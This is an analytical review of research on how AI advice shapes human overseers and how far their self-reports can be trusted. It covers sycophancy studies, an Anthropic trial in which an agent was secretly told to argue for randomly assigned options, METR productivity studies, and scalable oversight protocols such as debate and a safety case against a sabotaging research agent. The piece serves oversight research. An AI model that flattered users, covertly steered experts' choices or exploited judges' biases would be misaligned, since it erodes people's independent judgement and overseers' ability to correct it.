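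That comparison is questionable because a change in bias and a change in error are different quantities. One of the two methods for putting them on a common scale divides the change in bias by people's original bias, which was close to zero, so small errors could change the result considerably. The question about the algorithm's influence was also ambiguous. Participants chose in each trial how much weight to give the algorithm in a joint answer, and some may have been thinking of that weight when they answered.

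Another result avoids the problem of scale. People rated the biased and noisy algorithms as about equally influential, although only the biased one had detectably shifted their estimates to the right. They had failed to notice that the two algorithms influenced their judgement differently.

The ratings suggest that people judge an algorithm's influence partly by how good its advice seems. An overseer who did the same would recognise an accurate assistant's influence but overlook a biased one's. The ratings do not show how much people underestimated the biased algorithm's effect, because there is no correct score out of 7 for a shift of two percentage points.

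### Confident answers from bad advice

An overseer who does not know whether a piece of work is safe can say so and pass it to someone else. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know something. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

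The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of them correctly, so the study measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often AI gives it.

In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without AI, but only 6% and 3% when they could ask it. The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically.

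| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The AI led people to guess when they would otherwise have declined to answer. Correct answers also fell, which shows that it led some of them to give up answers they would have got right.

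Having money at stake helped in part. People who could choose whether to ask the AI asked it less often, and people gave more correct answers whether they had requested the advice or it appeared automatically. But they still did much worse than people without AI and still rarely declined to answer.

Only experiment 2 measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake, and 37.7 and 73.5 when money was at stake. People without AI declined to answer more questions, presumably with low confidence, but this explains little of the difference. Even if their confidence was zero every time they declined, it would have averaged only about 36 on the questions they answered when no money was at stake.

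Marcoccia and colleagues therefore show that AI advice can change people's answers and make them overconfident, but they do not show that people misjudge its influence. A participant who copied the AI's answer and felt 76% sure of it may have known exactly where the answer came from. Her mistake was to trust the AI, and she could not have known that the researchers had chosen questions it would get wrong. Answering more questions would have been sensible if the advice had usually been right, and the researchers have not tested whether people would decline to answer as rarely in that case.

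An overseer's confidence could still mislead her manager. Before consulting the AI, she might say that a case is beyond her. Afterwards, she might give a wrong verdict and report that she is fairly sure, and her manager could not tell from that report that she had been ready to pass the case on.

### Flattery that seems objective

Chatbots can also influence people through excessive agreement or flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

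Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe two of the experiments in detail in an earlier version of the paper. In one, 804 people imagined being in a dispute in which human readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either agreed with those readers or took the participant's side. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. People with the sycophantic model rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points out of seven for the imagined disputes and about one point for the real ones. They also rated its responses higher in quality and trusted it more.

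Participants described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the other model. In the conversations about real conflicts, each person used only one model, so they could not compare the two directly. The researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it was slanted too. Participants seem to have overlooked the slant in both models, even when it was against them.

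The influence of flattery is also harder to measure without a neutral model. The one-point difference in the real conflicts could have arisen because the flattering model reassured people, because the critical one made them doubt themselves, or both.

Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said that sycophantic responses affect people even when they recognise the flattery, and that people don't realise the sycophancy is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic" (Fortune, 2026). The two experiments described in the 2025 version cannot confirm that people are unaware of this effect, though it may well be true. Participants answered questions about the conflict and about the model's quality and trustworthiness, but none about how far the model had changed their minds.

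## Do experts know how far an AI agent shaped their work?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. The full paper (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*) describes a randomised trial that tested this assumption with 50 professional data analysts. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The analysts usually chose that option, and few of them mentioned the agent when explaining why. Several news reports concluded that the analysts had not noticed the agent's influence, but the evidence does not show this.

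### The farm advice problem

All 50 analysts practised causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each played the lead analyst for Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service that about 40% of its farms had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. It thought the service worth keeping if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity.

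The farms had chosen whether to join. If better-run farms were more likely to join, a simple comparison would overstate the service's effect, because those farms would have done better anyway. The analysts therefore had to decide how to compare the farms, and they faced three other choices that also had no single correct answer. The data scientist Turner (2026) reproduces the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The shares in the last column come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

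| Decision | Two defensible options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare the farms | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined, or all members | 81% |

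A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. Yield per hectare measures how much the land produces, while yield per unit of cost measures how much farmers get for their money. A difference-in-differences analysis compares how much the two groups of farms changed over time. This removes any lasting difference between them but assumes they would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Adjusting levels compares the farms' results directly after allowing for their recorded characteristics, and it can mislead if an important characteristic went unrecorded. Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, so the four together could put it on either side of the board's threshold.

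The analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation. For each analyst, the researchers flipped a virtual coon for each of the four choices and for the recommendation to decide which option the agent would favour. They gave the agent hidden instructions to adopt that option as its own view, raise it at the relevant point and make the strongest case the data allowed. The agent could not lie, invent data or conceal unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

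The agent's arguments were therefore honest, although the researchers concealed how it had formed its opinions. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the paper, the agent influenced people by arguing for only one side. It seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. On 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

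### Four measures of the agent's effect

The researchers registered four quantities in a public analysis plan. Each compares what analysts did when the agent favoured one side with what they did when it favoured the other. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the agent's preference had no effect.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
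|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Recommending a policy | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The 72-point effect is a flip rate: how much more often people choose an option when the agent favours it than when the agent favours the alternative. Across the four decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time and the other option 14% of the time. The flip rate is therefore about

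P(choose A | agent favours A) − P(choose A | agent favours B) = 86% − 14% = 72 percentage points.

新智元 gives a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83 points, so even the low end is a large effect.

If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, these figures imply that it changed about 36% of the decisions, not 72% or 86%. The analysts would have followed the agent whichever option it argued for on 72% of decisions, and chosen the same option regardless on the other 28%. But a coin flip picked the agent's side, so on about half of that 72% it argued for what the analyst would have chosen alone. An analyst who went along with the agent and said that she would have made the same choice without it would therefore be right about 50 times in 86.

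The fourth measure comes closest to recording analysts changing their minds. In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts changed their preference 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before turning to the agent. When the agent argued against two of the plan's choices, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

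The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation is less certain. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured closing it. That gap is not statistically significant by the usual standard, so the trial neither establishes a direct effect nor rules out a sizeable one. Results were also inconclusive on the third measure, which was whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy against their own figures, such as closing a service they had estimated to raise productivity by 6%. The researchers suggest that once an analyst had an estimate, the board's threshold left little room for judgement.

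By then, the agent may already have determined the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, which was outside the registered plan, the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The sample was so small that this improvement amounts to ten people at most. Still, the explanation is plausible, because the four decisions largely determine the estimate, which largely determines the recommendation.

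### What the analysts said about their work

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, unlike many people in choice blindness experiments. When they explained why they had picked one option over the other, 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

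The analysts also rated whose recommendation it was, and 52% considered it more their own than the agent's. Nobody guessed that someone had assigned the agent its opinions. The analysts rated their confidence in their recommendation from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (would stake their professional reputation on it). Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident as those who had gone against it at least once, averaging 71 and 73 respectively.

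### Were they unaware of the influence?

KIberblick's headline says that the experts followed the agent without noticing, and a Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says much the same. Herdağdelen and colleagues are more careful. They leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along, and say only that the analysts' own accounts "often did not reflect" the agent's influence.

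Most of the evidence that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence is that they didn't mention it, which is not the same as denying it. The questionnaire asked why they had preferred one option to another, and a professional would normally answer with a reason for the option, such as that the farmers care about costs. Answering "the agent suggested it" would explain where the reason came from, and might sound like admitting they hadn't done the job. Similarly, an economist who learned a method from a textbook doesn't usually cite the textbook when a client asks why she used it.

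The repeated arguments may even show some self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were comparing identical stockings, so their reasons could not have been right. But an analyst who is persuaded by an argument about costs and later gives it as her reason has correctly reported what changed her mind. Another analyst might write the same answer in the questionnaire because she sincerely believes the argument convinced her, when in fact she went along to save time. That would be confabulation. A third might know that she deferred, and write the same answer because it looks better.

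The ownership rating is no easier to interpret. People may regard a recommendation as their own because they did the work and take responsibility for it. The analysts also rated their ownership of the final recommendation, where the agent's direct effect was uncertain, not of the four decisions where its effect was large. An analyst who thought the estimate determined her recommendation would have been right about that last step, even if she never connected the estimate to the agent's advice. And nearly half of the analysts did not consider the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

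Some results suggest that analysts underestimated the agent's influence. The 15% share is low, because each analyst explained several decisions and had little reason to hide help that the researchers had supplied. Following the agent on everything did not make them less confident, though that may be because they trusted it.

An analyst could also know that the agent had persuaded her without knowing how easily it could have persuaded her of the opposite. She heard a good case for yield per hectare and concluded that it was the better measure. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have heard a good case for yield per unit of cost. She never heard that case, so she can't rely on memory to tell whether it would have persuaded her.

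Researchers could test this directly by asking each analyst, for each decision, whether she would have chosen the other option if the agent had argued for it. They could then compare the answers with the flip rate. If analysts said yes about 72% of the time, they would have a good idea of how susceptible they are, even if their explanations never mentioned the agent.

Turner thinks the trial suggests that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. But the figures he cites come from asking people why they chose an option, so they support a slightly different conclusion. A manager cannot tell from such an explanation whether the analyst weighed both options or heard the case for only one. This is true whether or not the analyst knew what the agent had done.

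### Who the experts were

The analysts came from a prescreened pool, and all passed a test of causal inference. Ninety percent rated themselves proficient or expert. But nearly a third had at most two years' experience of professional analysis, and they were new to farming. Someone who had worked with farm accounts for years would probably have had a view on how to measure productivity before using the agent. In the trial, the agent stated its view first on 77% of the decisions, and the researchers suspect that many analysts had not yet formed one. Much of the 72-point effect may therefore come from the agent supplying an opinion to analysts who had none.

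According to IT之家, experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far analysts followed the agent. The trial had only 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit of expertise. Evidence from other studies is mixed. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated tool.

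*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) found that expertise helped. Twenty professionals thought aloud while taking a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, though they finished less of the test. This is compatible with the Anthropic trial, because experts can learn to recognise invalid work, but neither option in the farm problem was invalid.

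### One task and an insistent agent

The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration stops researchers from choosing their measures after seeing which ones look impressive, and late registration gives less protection. But the delay seems unlikely to have produced an effect of 72 points, and two of the four registered measures were inconclusive.

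A more important limitation is that the trial used a single task with synthetic data and an agent instructed to take a side. An ordinary agent might push its preferences less, or set out both options when the choice is close. The 72 points are therefore a poor guide to how strongly agents steer analysts in everyday work.

However, agents do favour some options without being told to. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. A tendency built into a model would push all its users the same way, whereas coin flips push different analysts in different directions. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that teams using the same model could reach a false consensus. Ten analysts who all chose yield per hectare on the same agent's advice would seem to have chosen it independently, and each might give a good reason.

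### Analysts who worked without AI

Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI. Six of them (55%) made a serious error in their method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes for those who worked without AI and 65 minutes for those who used the agent.

Chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap in errors. But the researchers did not assign anyone to work alone, and analysts who chose to may have differed from the rest in skill or working habits. The comparison suggests that the agent prevented serious mistakes, but it does not show how many.

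If it did prevent them, the analysts had good reason to trust it, and that trust may have carried over to choices that technical competence can't settle. Writing sound code for a difference-in-differences analysis doesn't show that the method suits the problem. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for errors would not detect this kind of influence, because nothing is wrong with the decision. An overseer who checks an AI-assisted report for mistakes could correctly find none and still approve a conclusion that depends on the agent's preferences.

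### Developers who thought they were faster

Nobody can score an analyst's choice between two defensible methods as right or wrong, but a researcher can time someone's work and compare the result with that person's impression of how long it took. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects and, as the programmer Simon Willison explains, METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

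Before they started, the developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Given the margin of error, the slowdown could have been as small as 2% or as large as 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they estimated.

The developers were better placed than the farm analysts to judge what AI had done for them, because they had recently worked both with and without it. They still had to compare tasks of different sizes from memory. Their estimate afterwards was only four points from their forecast, which could mean they relied on a general belief that AI saves time. Outside experts whom METR asked to predict the result also greatly overestimated the benefit. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's suggestion that people explain their own behaviour with theories that outsiders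 share. However, the developers may also have been reporting that the work felt easier.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it is now a historical result. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, but reported in February 2026 that the results were an unreliable guide to the tools' current effect. A growing number of developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Returning developers appeared to take 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both margins of error included a slowdown. METR thinks the refusals probably made AI look less helpful than it was. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against treating the update as proof of an 18% gain.

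Both METR experiments measured speed, not judgement. A developer can be wrong about how long a task took and still know which of the AI's suggestions she accepted, and why. But the 2025 study shows that experienced professionals can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds up their work or slows it down. The refusals in the later experiment make such mistakes harder to correct, because a developer who never works without AI has no recent example of what she would do alone.

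## Which oversight protocols depend on what overseers say about themselves?

A mistaken self-report does harm only if someone relies on it, and most scalable oversight protocols rely on verdicts instead. In debate, for example, the judge's choice of winner decides which AI system gets the reward, and nobody needs to know why she made that choice. But people still rely on self-reports in four ways. Researchers use confidence ratings to weight verdicts, and they sometimes cite participants' descriptions of their strategies as evidence that a protocol works. Managers may take a reviewer's word that she judged independently. Developers may use people's ratings of how helpful an assistant was to evaluate or train it.

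### Confidence ratings

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used confidence ratings to combine several people's answers. They hired ten people to answer multiple-choice questions, first with the help of an early Anthropic chatbot and then alone. Five answered specialised exam questions. The other five answered questions about 5,000-word stories, with only five minutes for each question. The researchers left one person out of each group's results because those two, working alone, did better than the chatbot.

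Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 25% (a guess between four options) to 100%. For each option, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that the four remaining participants gave it, and the option with the highest score won:

score = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

Someone who was only guessing gave every option 25% and so had no effect on the result.

| | Exam questions, alone | Exam questions, with chatbot | Story questions, alone | Story questions, with chatbot |
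|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 54% | 80% | 38% | 75% |
| Average accuracy | 57% | 75% | 49% | 77% |
| Accuracy of the weighted vote | 66% | 78% | 50% | 86% |

The chatbot made people much more confident, but it also made them more accurate, and their average confidence stayed close to their average accuracy. The ratings were less reliable when Bowman and colleagues compared stated confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. With the chatbot, the average gap between the two doubled from 6 to 12 percentage points on the exam questions, but fell from 17 to 7 on the story questions.

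The weighted vote was far too confident. Its confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 of the exam questions, but it got only 81% of those right, so it was wrong about 16 times when it should have been wrong about once. The multiplication probably explains much of this, because it treats the four people as independent sources of evidence. If each of them is 80% sure of the same option and divides the other 20% equally between the remaining three, that option's score is more than 20,000 times any other option's. But if all four got the answer from the same chatbot, together they know little more than one of them does. The vote can therefore be badly overconfident even when each person's confidence is reasonable.

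If confidence ratings are wrong, a vote weighted by confidence may give the most weight to the people whom the assistant misled most. Researchers can still count the verdicts equally, although this doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Ratings that are merely too high can still be useful. If people who say they are 99% confident are right 80% of the time, and people who say 60% are right half the time, a tester who knows the correct answers can adjust for the exaggeration.

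*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open question whether developers could improve a model by giving less weight in training to choices that raters say they are less certain about, or to raters whose confidence is less accurate. Developers would need some cases with known answers to identify the raters whose confidence is inaccurate.

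An overseer's confidence can also determine who handles a case, but the experiments with film questions suggest that overseers who have AI advice would rarely ask an expert to take over.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, used the AI system's confidence instead. People and an AI rater judged whether statements were factual, and the researchers combined their ratings according to how confident the AI rater was. AI assistance made the human raters more accurate, but not more accurate than the AI rater alone, and the combined ratings were more accurate than either.

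This method requires the AI rater's confidence to rise with its accuracy, but overseers don't need to know when they are likely to be wrong. Some models may not meet this condition on confidence. Bowman and colleagues cite evidence that language models' confidence becomes less accurate after RLHF training for helpfulness.

### Strategies that participants describe

The participants in Bowman's experiment also described how they had used the chatbot. Some asked it about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions to expose inconsistencies. Others asked for facts and definitions before they asked for help with the question itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could check against the text. If these strategies produced the gains, overseers might be able to use them on more capable models too.

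Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam data and found little support for this. Participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who reset the conversation, as cross-examination requires, were also less likely to be right. These are only correlations, but they fit the simpler strategy of answering the questions you know and deferring to the chatbot on the rest.

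Some invented figures show how much that strategy could achieve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the other 60 from four options, so that she gets 55 right on average. A chatbot gets 60 of the 100 right, with the same accuracy on the questions she doesn't know. If she accepts its answers to those 60 questions, she gets 36 of them right, for a total of 76. She beats both her own score and the chatbot's without catching any of its mistakes. Her advantage over the chatbot disappears once it correctly answers every question she knows.

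The strategy doesn't explain the gain on the story questions, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy.

Even if the participants were wrong about what helped them, the measured improvement of 18 percentage points on the exam questions is still valid. But researchers can no longer explain it, so they lose their main reason to expect the same improvement with a more capable model.

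### Testing the strategies on unfamiliar questions

In their Study 1, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each of the 192 participants got four questions, each with two possible answers. They could question GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. The researchers told everyone that the model was usually but not always right, and taught them the strategies that Bowman's participants had described.

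Half the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before they began questioning it.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All participants, before any help | 55% |
| After questioning the model | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and questioning the model | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Overall, participants scored 71%, which is lower than they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave. The small difference between the two groups could easily have been due to chance. But participants moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not deferring blindly.

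Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when it was right. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result is still promising, because an oversight protocol is most useful when the model is wrong.

The transcripts show that cross-examination sometimes works. Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 40 of these cases, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from several replies. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer this time. Questioning the model contributed little to the other 12 correct answers, some of which were probably luck.

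Recchia and colleagues also tested the strategies by having GPT-3.5 imitate them. For each participant, they showed the model one of that person's conversations and asked it to use the same approach on 72 new questions. No participant's approach raised the model's accuracy from 75% to the target of 85%, though one raised it to 84.9%. That participant had held unusually long conversations, which may have worked mainly by giving the model more chances to reconsider. Looking for contradictions would also fail against a model that was consistently wrong or that deceived people competently.

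Study 1 also suggests that choosing overseers by how accurate their confidence is could favour those who defer most to the model. Recchia and colleagues measured this accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. People who had read the two arguments scored 0.38, while those who hadn't scored 0.33, probably because those who hadn't deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right.

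### Assurances of independence

A reviewer may say that an AI system's answer did not sway her because she checked the matter herself. One of Bowman's participants similarly wrote that asking for individual facts first "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". That may well be true, but the participant could not know what would have happened with a different approach.

Study 2 by Recchia and colleagues shows how someone can check an answer without judging it independently. They recruited 106 freelancers, each of whom answered 48 questions from much the same fields over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after reading it, and a final one after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. Participants were not allowed to use other AI systems, and they recorded their screens, so the researchers did not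 have to rely on participants' own accounts of what they had done.

Participants' own research raised their confidence even in GPT-4's wrong answers, including among the later participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who found that one claim in GPT-4's explanation was true may have become more confident in its conclusion, even if the mistake was elsewhere. She could truthfully say she had done her own research, even though she was leaning towards GPT-4's answer when she began.

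Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as the main groups, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so anyone who copied it would have scored close to the average. If many of the people who saw its answers relied on them, that would explain why their scores varied less. But ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answers lowered the best participants' scores, and the ten were not assigned to this group at random.

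Recchia and colleagues also warn of an "implicit consultancy effect". An overseer who knows or can guess what a model claims may lean towards agreeing before the protocol begins. Suppose she has to decide whether a highly capable model is telling the truth when it says it is safe. Even if she reads none of its arguments, she knows what it would say and may expect it to be right because it usually is.

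If a reviewer wrongly says she reached her verdict independently of the model, a manager who believes her will count one opinion twice, once from the model and once from her. Her verdict may still be right, and others can still examine any evidence she recorded. For example, if she notes which line of code convinced her, a colleague can read that line without relying on her account of how she reached her decision.

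### Ratings of how helpful the assistance was

Some protocols train both a model and the assistant that helps people oversee it. In recursive reward modelling, as Bowman and colleagues describe it, people judge a model's outputs with help from an AI critic, and they train the critic through the same kind of feedback. They may therefore have to judge which of two critiques is more useful.

If overseers prefer the critique that feels more helpful, training on their preferences will produce critics that feel helpful. People in the sycophancy experiments gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side, so such a critic might learn to reassure overseers. That reassurance could then affect their verdicts on the main model, spreading the original mistake to those verdicts. A wrong rating does less damage in a product survey, where the developer may still learn from it that people enjoyed using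 the tool or saved time.

Study 2 compared how helpful advice seemed with how much it helped. Half the participants received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. Specialists in each field reviewed the lists and thought that, whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one suggestion was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one. But participants who received the suggestions scored 73%, compared with 74% for those who did not, and they did no better on the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong.

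The specialists were partly right, since they thought only about 40% of all the suggestions were likely to help. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the poor suggestions may have wasted people's time. Even so, a specialist's opinion that a suggestion should help could not replace testing whether it did. An overseer who knows less about the subject would probably find it even harder to tell which suggestions help.

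Developers can measure an argument's influence without asking people how helpful it was. In market-making, a proposal also described by Bowman and colleagues, an AI system earns a reward for producing the argument that most changes a judge's predicted verdict. But a bad argument can change a verdict as much as a good one, so the proposal still depends on the judge recognising sound arguments in the end.

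### What debate asks of a judge

Debate also avoids asking people to explain themselves. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell start from the possibility that people can't reliably report the reasoning behind their values. They suggest that people may still be able to judge particular cases, and that developers could train AI systems on those judgements. Debate is meant to improve the judgements by giving people arguments they would not have thought of.

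Irving and Askell hypothesize that the most convincing arguments two skilled debaters can make will lead to true, useful answers. For that to hold, the judge has to choose correctly often enough, but she doesn't have to know why. If she rules for the honest side, the training signal is the same whether she explains her decision accurately or confabulates a reason.

In Irving and Askell's sample questionnaire, judges read a debate between two human experts and say who was telling the truth. They also rate how useful another judge's questioning of the debaters was, and how confident they are before and after reading the debate. They give the first confidence rating before they start reading, so the questionnaire doesn't depend on their memory of an earlier opinion. Only the answer about who was truthful decides the debate. If the other answers were wrong, researchers would learn less about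 how to improve debate, but the winner would stay the same.

Debate might even make up for poor introspection, because a debater can point out a bias that the judge hasn't noticed in herself. Irving and Askell think that debate could work well with a biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone reveals the bias. The experiments on one-sided writing assistants give some reason for doubt, because people who knew about the assistant's slant still moved towards its position. But those people heard only one side, while an opponent in a debate can also explain what is wrong with the argument.

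If the judge won't adjust, debate could make her judgement worse, because skilled debaters would learn to exploit her prejudices. The winning argument might be more misleading than anything she would have believed unaided. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, though they call this only an intuition.

They also describe a judge's mistake that no self-report would have revealed. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present throughout misunderstood the question and so believed the lying debater. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a later debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest side. Two informal debates are very weak evidence, but they suggest why it may help if judges think aloud during a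 debate instead of explaining themselves afterwards.

Questions about values blur the distinction between verdicts and self-reports. Unlike a judge who says that a program contains a bug, a judge who says that she would rather live under one policy than another is partly describing herself, and there may be no separate answer to compare hers with. Sophie Bridgers, replying to a comment on a summary of *Human-AI Complementarity*, agreed that "introspection and preference judgments" can be unreliable. She suggested that people could also deliberate with one another and use AI to work out the consequences of the values they express.

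### Debate and consultancy experiments

Researchers have tested debate mainly by comparing it with consultancy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate. Akbir Khan and colleagues also found an advantage for debate in 2024. In their experiments, judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and so became less accurate.

These results come from tasks where the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as the full text of a story. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benefit had not carried over to tasks where the judge had much the same information as the debaters.

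Standard consultancy is also easy to outperform, because a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is right only half the time. Open consultancy, where the AI system chooses its own side, is harder to outperform. A judge who always agreed with the model in either of Recchia's studies would have scored 75%.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues made this harder comparison in 2024 using weak language models as judges. Debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy overall, but it helped when the model under oversight was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern with people in Study 1, where reading an argument for each answer resembled a very short debate.

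In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy by a modern frontier model. In the version of their paper published in March 2026, they stress that they tested only simple protocols and that their results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. A protocol with several rounds of debate, better debaters or trained judges could do better.

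### When judges share a mistake

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research by producing false results.

The developer would have to show that the agent had learned to debate well, that debating well requires it to be honest most of the time, that it would stay honest in use, and that its remaining errors could not cause a disaster. This requires that judges are not consistently wrong in the same way, but not that they know what influenced them.

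Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training. To see why, suppose the winner of each debate receives a reward of 1 and the loser receives −1. If the judge chooses the honest debater with probability p, that debater's average reward is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

With p = 0.7, the average is 0.4. A more careless judge, with p = 0.55, reduces it to 0.1, but the average still favours honesty. Randomly reversed preference labels weaken a reward model's training signal in much the same way.

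Now suppose that judges tend to trust arguments that contain precise figures, and that p falls to 0.4 when the dishonest debater uses them. The honest debater's average reward in those debates is −0.2, so training teaches the system to support false claims with precise figures. Adding more judges with the same weakness would make the training signal more consistent but would not correct it.

A judge can't flag such a mistake when she makes it, because if she could tell that the figures had misled her, she would change her verdict. She may know that she is poor at some kinds of question, such as those involving probability, and a developer can then avoid those questions. But a mistake she doesn't recognise feels to her like a correct decision, so she may report high confidence in it. Weighting verdicts by confidence could then give the mistake more influence.

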